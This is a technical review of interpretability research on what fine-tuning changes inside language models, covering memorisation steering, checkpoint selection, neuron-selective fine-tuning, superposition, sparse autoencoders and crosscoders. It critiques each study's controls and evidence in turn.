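Steering towards inferred answers worked better than the reverse in every case. In GPT-2 Medium, the reverse left 33.8% of answers unchanged and turned another 30.4% into answers of neither kind.

Huang and colleagues trained new LoRA weights with another random seed and shifted the same coordinates. Most answers still changed as intended, so the coordinates weren't specific to one training run. Both runs started from the same frozen model, which keeps their coordinates numbered the same way. The same check would probably fail for two GPT-2 models trained from scratch.

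The cross-task results are much weaker. Neurons from the arithmetic task steered Llama towards inferred colours as often as the in-context task's own neurons did, but rarely towards memorised ones. Neurons from the in-context task hardly worked on arithmetic. If there is a general switch between memorising and generalising, these neurons capture only part of it.

In a control, the researchers shifted random neurons by random amounts, and none of the resulting answers were of either kind. They take this as evidence that the choice of neurons matters. But each random shift could be as large as the largest shift in the real intervention, so the random shifts were probably larger on average and broke the model. A fairer control would shift random neurons by the same amounts as the selected ones. Some tests may also have been very small. Two of the results for steering Llama from codes to sums,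 92.3% and 15.4%, match 12 and 2 successes out of 13.

An even more important issue is that what the models learned in the arithmetic task is closer to a planted shortcut than to memorised single examples. Training always paired the special numbers with the code, whatever came before them, so a model that gives the code for new first numbers has correctly learned the rule it was taught. All memorised answers in this task are also codes and all others are sums, so a late-layer neuron's activation could differ between the two simply because the model is about to produce a different kind of token.

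Huang and colleagues also found that the frozen weights of Llama's attention blocks produced much larger mean differences than the LoRA additions, and concluded that the signal comes from the pretrained model. But the pretrained model couldn't have stored Vicky's colours or the ten codes. LoRA changes the inputs to frozen weights in later layers, so fine-tuning can still cause differences there.

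To apply this method to a real fine-tuned model, a developer would first need examples of the model's memorised answers. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports single MLP neurons whose activations clearly separate memorised tokens from others, but the researchers found them by comparing tokens they had already labelled, so their method has the same requirement. Such a neuron may help to detect memorised text, but a model can contain memorised text without being overfitted.

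### Memorising without overfitting

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer from scratch to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model eventually memorised almost all the wrong answers but still added new numbers almost perfectly, so even a perfect detector of memorisation would not show that a model generalises poorly.

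The inputs that the neurons responded to hardly changed either. Du and colleagues compared the final model with a checkpoint from before it memorised the wrong answers. For 3536 + 4028, the training data gave 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and still did after training. But its activation on this one problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, a change that would barely be visible in its responses across thousands of problems. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the upper MLP layers, the model lost many of its memorised answers but could still add.

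The model also continued to compute the correct answer in its middle layers before replacing it with the memorised one. If larger models work this way, this could explain why Huang and colleagues found it easier to steer towards inferred answers. Disrupting the memorised answer would let the model output the answer it had already computed, whereas steering towards a memorised answer requires retrieving a specific association. The result also suggests that memorisation and generalisation use many of the same mechanisms, rather than the separate pathways that Huang and colleagues propose.

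### Compared with watching validation loss

Validation loss, the average loss on held-out examples, is the usual alternative, but it isn't always a good one because it can rise even when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on nine held-out reviews and 0.4 on a tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and its mean loss is 0.55. After more training, the probabilities are 0.99 on the nine and 0.001 on the tenth. Accuracy is still 90%, but the loss has risen to 0.70 because the model is now very confident in its one wrong answer. *Don't stop me now* (2026) cites earlier work that found a few examples with extremely high loss raising the average while accuracy stayed the same or improved.

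The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can perform worse than a later one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models to act as agents that answer questions. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after one pass through the training data, but the success rate was always highest after three or more passes. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between loss and performance in pretraining on repeated data.

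*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares ways of choosing a checkpoint after fine-tuning on small datasets. One method, checkpoint agreement, needs no labels. It finds the most common answer to each held-out question across all checkpoints of a run, then selects the checkpoint that gives these answers most often. The table shows test accuracy relative to keeping the last checkpoint, in percentage points.

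| Selection rule | Mathematics (60 runs) | Common-sense questions (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Highest accuracy on held-out questions | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 |

Choosing by validation loss was worse than not choosing at all. The gains from the other two rules were too small to distinguish from zero. The runs were short, at most 756 training steps, so stopping early may help more in longer fine-tuning.

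To find out whether a fine-tuned model has overfitted, a developer should therefore measure its task accuracy on held-out examples, and treat a rise in validation loss as a reason to check rather than as proof. Neither Morcos and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues tested their measures on successive checkpoints of a large language model, so there is no evidence that either measure would pick a better checkpoint than these simple rules. If labels are the problem, checkpoint agreement is easier to compute than mutual information, and Chang and colleagues have at least tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

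Shortcuts are the strongest reason to look at neurons, because accuracy on similar held-out data can't reveal them, and neither can agreement between checkpoints that all rely on the same shortcut. Higher mutual information than in a trusted model of the same architecture would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't identify the shortcut. A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly, for example by replacing "Ortega" with another name and checking whether the predicted label changes.

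## Does it help to fine-tune only selected neurons?

A developer can train only selected neurons and freeze the rest of the model. This is a practical way to test measures of which neurons matter for a task. If a measure picks the right neurons, training them should teach the task better than training the same number of random neurons, and should do less damage to the model's other abilities.

The comparison with random neurons is essential because training fewer weights can help by itself, for instance by reducing overfitting. A method may therefore beat full fine-tuning even if its choice of neurons makes no difference.

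### Neurons that changed most in a first run

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus on Neuron*, describe a method called neuron-level fine-tuning (NeFT). They first fine-tune the whole model and compare each neuron's weights before (w) and after (w′):

similarity = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

One method selects the neurons with the lowest similarity between their weights before and after fine-tuning, which are the neurons whose weights changed direction the most. It then fine-tunes the original model again, setting the gradients of all other weights to zero so that only the selected neurons change.

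A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix in an MLP block. The reported parameter counts imply 4,096 weights per neuron, which is the number of input weights, or of output weights, that an MLP neuron has in Llama 2 7B. The method therefore seems able to train a neuron's input weights and freeze its output weights, or the reverse. It doesn't train the gate weights.

Xu and colleagues tested NeFT on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives BLEU scores for translation and ROUGE-L, a similar measure of overlap, for Chinese summaries of English texts.

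| Method | Weights trained | English–Chinese, 20,000 pairs | English–Chinese, 100,000 pairs | English–Maori | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 22.2 | 26.4 | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| All MLP input and output weights | 41% | 24.4 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 9% | 27.2 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 18.7 |
| NeFT | 9% | 28.7 | 30.5 | 13.9 | 23.3 |

NeFT did best in most of the tests, but full fine-tuning was a weak baseline. With 20,000 sentence pairs, even training only the word vectors, 2% of the weights, scored higher (23.5) than full fine-tuning. Some of NeFT's advantage over full fine-tuning therefore probably comes from training fewer weights. The comparison with LoRA is fairer because both methods train the same share of weights, but LoRA also changes the attention blocks, so the methods differ in more than their choice of neurons.

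To test whether the choice of neurons matters, Xu and colleagues started with NeFT at 3% of the weights and added either more of the most-changed neurons or some of the least-changed ones. Adding the least-changed neurons gave worse translations, so the ranking contains useful information. But the least-changed neurons are an extreme comparison. A random set would include both kinds and might do nearly as well as NeFT's.

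The exact selection hardly matters. When Xu and colleagues chose the neurons after only 800 steps of the first run, the BLEU score was 28.5 instead of 28.7. When 3% of the weights were selected, the early and late selections shared 63% of their neurons, compared with about 7% expected by chance. NeFT seems to select from a group of largely interchangeable neurons.

There is little evidence on how fine-tuning only selected neurons affects other abilities. After training on English–Chinese translation, the model's score on Hindi–Chinese was 2.4 when NeFT trained 0.4% of the weights and 0.5 when it trained 9%. LoRA's score fell from 2.9 at rank 8 to 0.1 at rank 256. Training more weights apparently did more damage, but all these translations were very poor.

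### Neurons with a large estimated effect

NeFT needs a first training run to find its neurons. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, estimate instead how much the loss L on the task's examples would change if they set a neuron's activation h to zero:

relevance = |h × ∂L/∂h|

This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They trained the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest relevance for each task and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B.

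| | Six classification tasks | Six text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| After training random neurons | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| After training selected neurons | 83.2 | 37.0 |

In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model on all the tasks and then set some neurons to zero. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the average classification score from 87.7 to 76.0, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 84.8.

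This may be weaker evidence for the selection than it looks, because the random neurons did suspiciously badly. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, fine-tuning them took accuracy from 35.3% to 34.7%, about what guessing would give. Yet 10% of the MLP neurons contain hundreds of millions of weights, and the smallest LoRA that Xu and colleagues trained learned to translate well with only 20 million.

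The selected neurons may do better than random ones because they learn faster. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation h, and the gradient for its input weights is proportional to ∂L/∂h. The relevance score multiplies these two quantities, so it tends to select the neurons that will learn fastest. Random neurons might catch up with longer training or a higher learning rate. If so, the result shows which neurons learn the task most easily, but doesn't show that the others can't learn it.

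Leng and Xiong also varied the share of neurons they trained. For a single task, performance kept rising as they trained more neurons. When they trained three tasks together, performance peaked at 70% of the neurons for classification and 50% for text generation. They attribute this to interference between tasks.

Leng and Xiong therefore propose a method for learning tasks in sequence. For each new task, the developer finds the most relevant neurons and trains only those. A variant also weights each task's neurons when the model is in use, according to how similar the tasks are. They report that this approach reduces catastrophic forgetting on two benchmarks.

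Fine-tuning only selected neurons can't fully protect what the model learned from an earlier task. A neuron that is relevant to both tasks gets new weights during the second, and a neuron selected only for the second may also activate on texts from the first. Leng and Xiong found that tasks that share more relevant neurons generally transfer better to each other. Shared neurons can therefore help one task benefit from another but also expose it to interference.

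Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, use a similar score to identify neurons specific to one programming language. For each language, they average |h| × |∂L/∂h| over code samples. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and it also ranks near the top overall. For example, a neuron that scores 0.9 for Python and 0.5 for Java would pass the first test, but it would fail if its Java score were 0.7.

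They developed this score because LAPE, the entropy measure of language specificity, worked poorly on code. Ablating the "Java" neurons that LAPE found in Llama 3.1 8B slightly improved the model's Java, and ablating its "Python" neurons hurt JavaScript much more than Python. With the new score, ablation mainly hurt the intended language. The selected neurons made up less than 0.7% of all neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.5% in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

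Yin and colleagues report that fine-tuning guided by these neurons was better than LoRA at teaching models to generate code, and they attribute this to less forgetting. But a comparison with LoRA can't show how much of the gain came from choosing these particular neurons.

### Neurons that every task depends on

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that matter for everything a model does. They run the model on four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and find the neurons in each weight matrix that are among the most active on all four. They then set more and more of the top-ranked neurons to zero until the model stops working. They call the neurons responsible for this collapse keystone neurons. Some are in the attention blocks, because they count every output of a weight matrix as a neuron.

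Keystone neurons usually make up less than 0.2% of the total. Llama 3.1 8B has 30 of them among 1,245,184 neurons, and its instruct version has 90. Setting those 90 to zero lowered the instruct model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71.3% to 0%, while doing the same to 90 random neurons lowered it to 70.6%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would still get about 25% right by guessing. A score of 0% means the model no longer produced valid answers, so the test can't show whether keystone neurons store any knowledge.

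Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned only the keystone neurons. They report that this improved mathematics and safety more than full fine-tuning did, and damaged other abilities less. None of the four prompts was about safety, so if the result holds, a developer can teach a model a new behaviour without finding neurons specific to it.

One possible reason is that all later computation depends on these few neurons, so small changes to them have large effects. This also makes them risky to train. In two Qwen2.5 models, multiplying keystone neurons' outputs by a constant quickly ruined performance, whereas much larger changes to random neurons did not. Only a comparison with equally small sets of other neurons would show whether keystone neurons are an especially good choice for fine-tuning.

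### When random neurons do just as well

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to improve a model's performance in languages for which it had no task examples. They used LAPE to find neurons specific to each language in Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 English examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the MLP blocks, they restricted LoRA to the selected neurons:

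W′ = W + M ⊗ (BA)

Here M contains a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each frozen weight, and ⊗ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The researchers then tested the model in other languages.

| Test language | Ordinary transfer from English | English neurons | Test language's neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Hindi | 75.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
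| Urdu | 70.0% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |

None of the selections helped, and training random MLP neurons gave similar results. But Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention blocks and the classifier in every case. They suggest that training the attention blocks was enough to learn the task, in which case training any group of MLP neurons would add little.

Another reason to expect little from fine-tuning the Hindi neurons is that all the training examples were in English. These neurons are rarely active on English text, so the experiment hardly trained them. This objection doesn't apply to the English neurons, but fine-tuning them didn't help either.

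LAPE measures only how narrowly a neuron responds, whereas Leng and Xiong's score estimates its effect on the task. This could explain why one selection beat random neurons and the other didn't, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The next table shows how each study tested its selection.

| Study | Basis for choosing neurons | Main comparison for training | Better than the comparison? |
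|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Change in weights during a first run | Full fine-tuning, LoRA and least-changed neurons | Mostly |
| Leng and Xiong | Estimated effect on the loss | Random neurons | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Yin and colleagues | Activation and gradient in one programming language | LoRA | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues | High activation on four different prompts | Full fine-tuning | Yes |
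| Mondal and colleagues | Activity in one human language | Random neurons | No |

Yin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues also used random neurons as a control, but in ablation experiments. Those experiments provide evidence that the model depends on the selected neurons, but they don't establish that a developer should train them.

### Do the important parts change during training?

Neurons selected before fine-tuning may no longer be the right ones afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026). They followed Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B through ten passes over the training data, measuring each model's circuit for a task 20 times per pass. A circuit is the set of components and connections that matter most for the task.

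The components here are whole weight matrices rather than neurons. For each connection between two matrices, they measured the effect I on the model's output when they replaced the signal passing through it. They define the distance between two circuits as

distance = Σ |I before − I after|

where the sum runs over all connections, and they rescale the result so that tasks are comparable. The table gives distances in Mistral 7B, in units of 10⁻⁵.

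| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Recalling facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Recalling facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" for a name | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Attention changed much more than the MLP blocks in every task except the last. Circuits also changed when the model already answered all the training examples correctly.

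Some of the difference may come from how it was measured. The formula adds up changes over connections without dividing by the number of connections, and the attention blocks contain many more of the matrices in this analysis. Attention circuits were also harder to measure reliably. When Chen and colleagues compared circuits from two random samples of the same task's data, the rank correlation for arithmetic was 0.45 for attention and 0.66 for MLP blocks, so part of the apparent change in attention could be noise.

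The results are only indirect evidence about individual neurons. One MLP matrix contains weights for thousands of neurons. Many of them could exchange roles during fine-tuning without changing the matrix's overall effect, so a stable MLP circuit doesn't imply stable neurons.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning helps in choosing which matrices to train. They trained the 800 matrices that mattered most in the original model, roughly a fifth of the total, and compared this with training 800 random ones. Both did better than full fine-tuning, but the chosen matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. For arithmetic, they also tried sets of 500 to 4,000 matrices, and accuracy was between 71% and 76% with chosen matrices and between 72% and 75% with random ones.

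They conclude that locations found before training go out of date, and that training only those locations can freeze parts the model will need later. However, the arithmetic experiment can't show whether selection protects other abilities, because accuracy on the task the model was supposed to retain was close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, whichever matrices they trained.

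Chen and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies succeeded because many of them tried to edit or remove facts, which depend more on the MLP blocks, where circuits move less. When they trained a model to forget biological knowledge, training the chosen matrices gave a forgetting score of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random ones. For the skill of continuing a repeated sequence, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%. These results fit the explanation, but a difference of two percentage points on one kind of knowledge is weak evidence for it.

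In a further test on arithmetic, they fine-tuned the model fully, found the circuit afterwards, and used it to choose which matrices of the original model to train. This worked much better than using the early circuit. NeFT similarly chooses its neurons after a first fine-tuning run. Leng and Xiong's relevance scores, by contrast, can be computed from the original model, and training the neurons they select still works much better than training random ones. The results may conflict because one method selects matrices and the other neurons, or because the model learned so little in Leng and Xiong's experiment when only random neurons were trained.

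### Predicting which weights will matter

Choosing neurons after a full training run takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to fine-tune twice. In August 2026, three of the same researchers proposed a way to avoid this in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. Chen and colleagues replace the first run with a short trial run that goes through 1% of the data once, at 1% of the usual learning rate. They then extrapolate from the trial to estimate each neuron's effect after full fine-tuning.

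Let θ be all the model's weights before training and Δθ their change in the trial run. E(θ) is a neuron's effect on the task's output, estimated by attribution patching, and S(θ) is the gradient of that effect with respect to the weights. The estimate for the fully trained model θ* is

E(θ*) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where K is the number of trial-sized steps that full training is assumed to equal. In words, the future effect is the present effect plus the average rate of change along the way, multiplied by the distance travelled.

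Suppose a neuron's effect is 0.02 now and is growing by 0.002 per step. If K is 50 and the effect would be growing by 0.006 per step after those 50 steps, the average growth is 0.004 per step. The estimated effect after training is 0.02 + 50 × 0.004 = 0.22.

The formula assumes that training continues in a straight line along the trial run's direction, although real gradients change direction as the model learns. It also assumes that the average of the first and last rates is close to the average over the whole path. Chen and colleagues argue that errors from this second assumption hardly affect the ranking of neurons. Attribution patching also treats the network as linear, and Chen and colleagues use a further approximation to avoid calculating second derivatives.

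The ranking depends almost entirely on the extrapolation, and therefore on these assumptions. Even for the top-ranked components, the extrapolated part was at least ten times larger than the present effect.

Choosing K is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues average over ten random values, but the best range depends on the task. It was about 10 to 80 for tasks the model couldn't do at first and below 10 for tasks it could already do fairly well. They found these ranges by comparing the estimates with a fully fine-tuned model, but the method is supposed to make full fine-tuning unnecessary. They also trained a small network to predict K from the model's activations, but they trained it on the same comparisons.

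In these experiments, a "neuron" is a single weight. Chen and colleagues trained the top 20% of the weights in Mistral 7B, about 1.4 billion, and compared several ways of choosing them.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Largest effect before training | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Largest effect after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
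| Largest extrapolated effect | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Full fine-tuning did little better than guessing on the arithmetic questions, which had seven options. Training a random fifth of the weights did much better, which confirms that beating full fine-tuning is poor evidence that a selection method works. Choosing by the effect before training did slightly worse than choosing at random on logic, but better on arithmetic.

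The extrapolation beat the random control by a wide margin in both tasks, but in arithmetic, measuring effects after the trial run already gave most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues also tried ranking whole matrices and giving the more important ones a higher LoRA rank. With this version, the extrapolation reached 100% on arithmetic, and the trial run alone reached 99.6%. The advantage of extrapolating was larger on problems with longer numbers or more steps.

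They also compared the method with five earlier ones that select what to train. The best of these, CircuitLoRA, reached 97.7% on logic and 98.6% on arithmetic, close to the new method's results for single weights. Both methods preserved general abilities better than the other four, scoring 60% to 62% compared with 31% to 53%.

Training results can improve even when the predictions are inaccurate. On four other tasks, only 30% to 34% of the 50 weights with the largest predicted effects were also among the top 50 in the fully fine-tuned model, compared with 18% to 26% for the two simpler methods. Because a fifth of all weights were trained, the exact top 50 may matter little, as with NeFT's interchangeable neurons.

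Chen and colleagues report that the method also did best on arithmetic with five or six steps in Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 30B. However, all the tasks required a single-token answer. The researchers acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning usually teaches a model to write long replies, and that there is no established way to measure which neurons will matter for those.

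## Is a single neuron the right thing to track?

Tracking individual neurons through fine-tuning makes most sense if each neuron represents one concept. But the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons assumes that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. If so, a change in what a neuron responds to may mean only that it mixes the same concepts in different proportions.

### Three concepts in two neurons

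Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Each concept has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations, and there are more directions than neurons, so they can't all be at right angles. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents war, law and praise. The table gives each neuron's activation when one concept is present at full strength, before and after fine-tuning on film reviews.

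| Concept | Neuron 1 before | Neuron 2 before | Neuron 1 after | Neuron 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Praise | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning has rotated the direction for praise by 30 degrees and left the directions for war and law unchanged. TX-Ray records only the most active neuron for each word. If each concept has one word, TX-Ray lists "war" for neuron 1 and "law" and "praise" for neuron 2 before fine-tuning. Afterwards it lists "war" and "praise" for neuron 1 and only "law" for neuron 2. The Hellinger distance between before and after is about 0.52 for both neurons. The layer still represents the same three concepts, although neuron 1 seems to have started responding to praise and neuron 2 seems to have become more selective. Later layers can still use praise if their weights change to match the rotation.

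Superposition can make a mix of concepts indistinguishable from another concept. Before fine-tuning, for example, a text with war at half strength and law at 0.87 produces the same activations as praise. Such confusion does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together, so superposition suits concepts that are absent from most texts.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The LessWrong research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes of polysemanticity. One is that the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons represent war as (0.8, 0.6) and praise as (−0.6, 0.8), there are as many neurons as concepts, but each neuron responds to both. Fine-tuning could rotate the two directions together, which would change how strongly each neuron responds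 to each concept without making the concepts any harder to distinguish.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the corpus, even if the model doesn't change. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran over 600,000 sentences from four corpora through BERT without fine-tuning it. For a sample of neurons, they read the ten sentences with the highest activations. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats and briefcases.

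Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions in the same space, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. Since random directions did as well as neurons, a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. These neurons are coordinates of the last layer's output, and they may correspond to concepts less closely than MLP hidden units do.

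Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mostly to geometry. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported 1.6 patterns per list and another only 0.56.

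A few associations between neurons and words held in all four corpora. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only about 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

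A neuron that seems to detect praise in film reviews may respond to something quite different in legal texts. Rethmeier and colleagues ran the same reviews through a model before and after fine-tuning, but this is not enough to establish what a neuron responds to. Recording what activates it in several corpora would show whether fine-tuning changed its responses generally or only on reviews.

### Encoded information and used information

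Rankings from probes have a different weakness, because the model may not use the neurons they select. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the top-ranked neurons of multilingual BERT, they moved each one towards another value of the property. For Spanish gender, for example, they shifted a neuron's value h on a masculine word by

h′ = h + α × (mean on feminine words − mean on masculine words)

where α ranged from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. They counted a success if the model predicted the same word in the other gender, but not if it predicted an unrelated word.

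The table gives the success rates in layer 12 and the number of neurons after which changing more made little difference to the success rate. The Gaussian probe assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve for each label.

| Property | Ranked by linear probe | Ranked by Gaussian probe | Ranked by mean differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
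| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian probe was generally the more accurate of the two at predicting properties, but its ranking of neurons was the worst for changing the model's output. This is good evidence that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses. The ranking by mean differences did well, but that result is less conclusive because the test shifts each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, so this ranking selects the neurons that the test will move furthest.

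A model may still use a group of neurons even if ablating them has no effect, at least when the neurons are coordinates of a layer's output. In layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero without causing more errors. For Spanish gender in that layer, zeroing the 50 coordinates with the highest mean difference caused errors in 1% of cases, while shifting the same 50 caused errors in 49%. Most of the errors from shifting were the right word in the other gender.

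### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, a researcher can try to find the directions and track them instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where z has one entry per feature and usually many more entries than x. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

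‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

so the SAE has to reconstruct x accurately while using as little feature activation as possible. In the two-neuron example, an ideal SAE would have three features, and only the one for praise would be active on praise.

An SAE trained before fine-tuning may describe the fine-tuned model badly. After the rotation, praise produces the activations (0.87, 0.5). Using the old directions, the description with the least total activation is 0.58 of war plus 0.58 of praise:

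0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.58 × (0.5, 0.87) ≈ (0.87, 0.5)

The war feature now seems to be active on reviews that have nothing to do with war. Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model would fix this, but feature 7 in the new SAE needn't correspond to feature 7 in the old one. The researcher would have to match features between the two SAEs before comparing them, as with neurons in separately pretrained models.

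### Crosscoders and falsely new concepts

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of features for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the activations after layer 13. For each input, a crosscoder computes a single activation fⱼ for feature j, but it learns two directions, bⱼ for reconstructing the base model and cⱼ for reconstructing the chat model:

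base activations ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ

chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼcⱼ

(leaving out constant terms). If a concept rotates during fine-tuning, bⱼ and cⱼ will point in different directions. If it is absent from the base model, bⱼ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

A value of 0.5 means that the lengths are equal, and Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9. Earlier work had suggested that such features were concepts introduced by fine-tuning. But the original training loss can produce them even when the concept exists in both models, because it adds a penalty proportional to

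Σ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

One resulting error is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature for refusals has an activation of 1, and its contribution has length 1 in the chat model but only 0.3 in the base model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.8, keeping the base direction at its correct length adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the loss. Removing it adds only the squared reconstruction error, 0.3² = 0.09. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, which makes Δ equal 1 instead of the 0.85 that the correct lengths would give.

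The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two features, one chat-only and one base-only. If the concept's contribution has length 1 in both models, a shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The two separate features have a penalty of 1 each, so the total is the same and the penalty does not favour the correct description. The researchers found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

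Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, here an average of 100 at a time. Keeping a weak base direction then no longer adds a penalty, and two separate features use twice as much of the limit as a shared one.

To check whether a chat-only feature was really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues calculated how well its chat direction explained each model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed this test, while most of those from BatchTopK passed. The original method also found more chat-only features, so simply counting them would have overestimated how many concepts were new.

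They then added some of the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared its next-token predictions with the chat model's. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the predictions near the start of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the original method, the features with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest.

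Many of the chat-only features had clear meanings, such as harmful requests and false statements by the user. One was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?". About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at these markers alone brought its predictions at least as close to the chat model's as the best half of the features did.

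Crosscoders still miss a lot. Over whole replies, adding all the features closed 59% of the gap, but adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active on different texts, which is one of the main distinctions a study of fine-tuning should make.

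### Supervised fine-tuning through frozen features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied the effects of SFT alone. Chopra started with the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B, for which Google has released SAEs (Gemma Scope 2), and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving math word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The tool-calling task had 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each.

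Chopra compared activations before and after fine-tuning in layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26 layers, first directly and then as SAE features. The SAEs stayed frozen and had 262,144 features per layer. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
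| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

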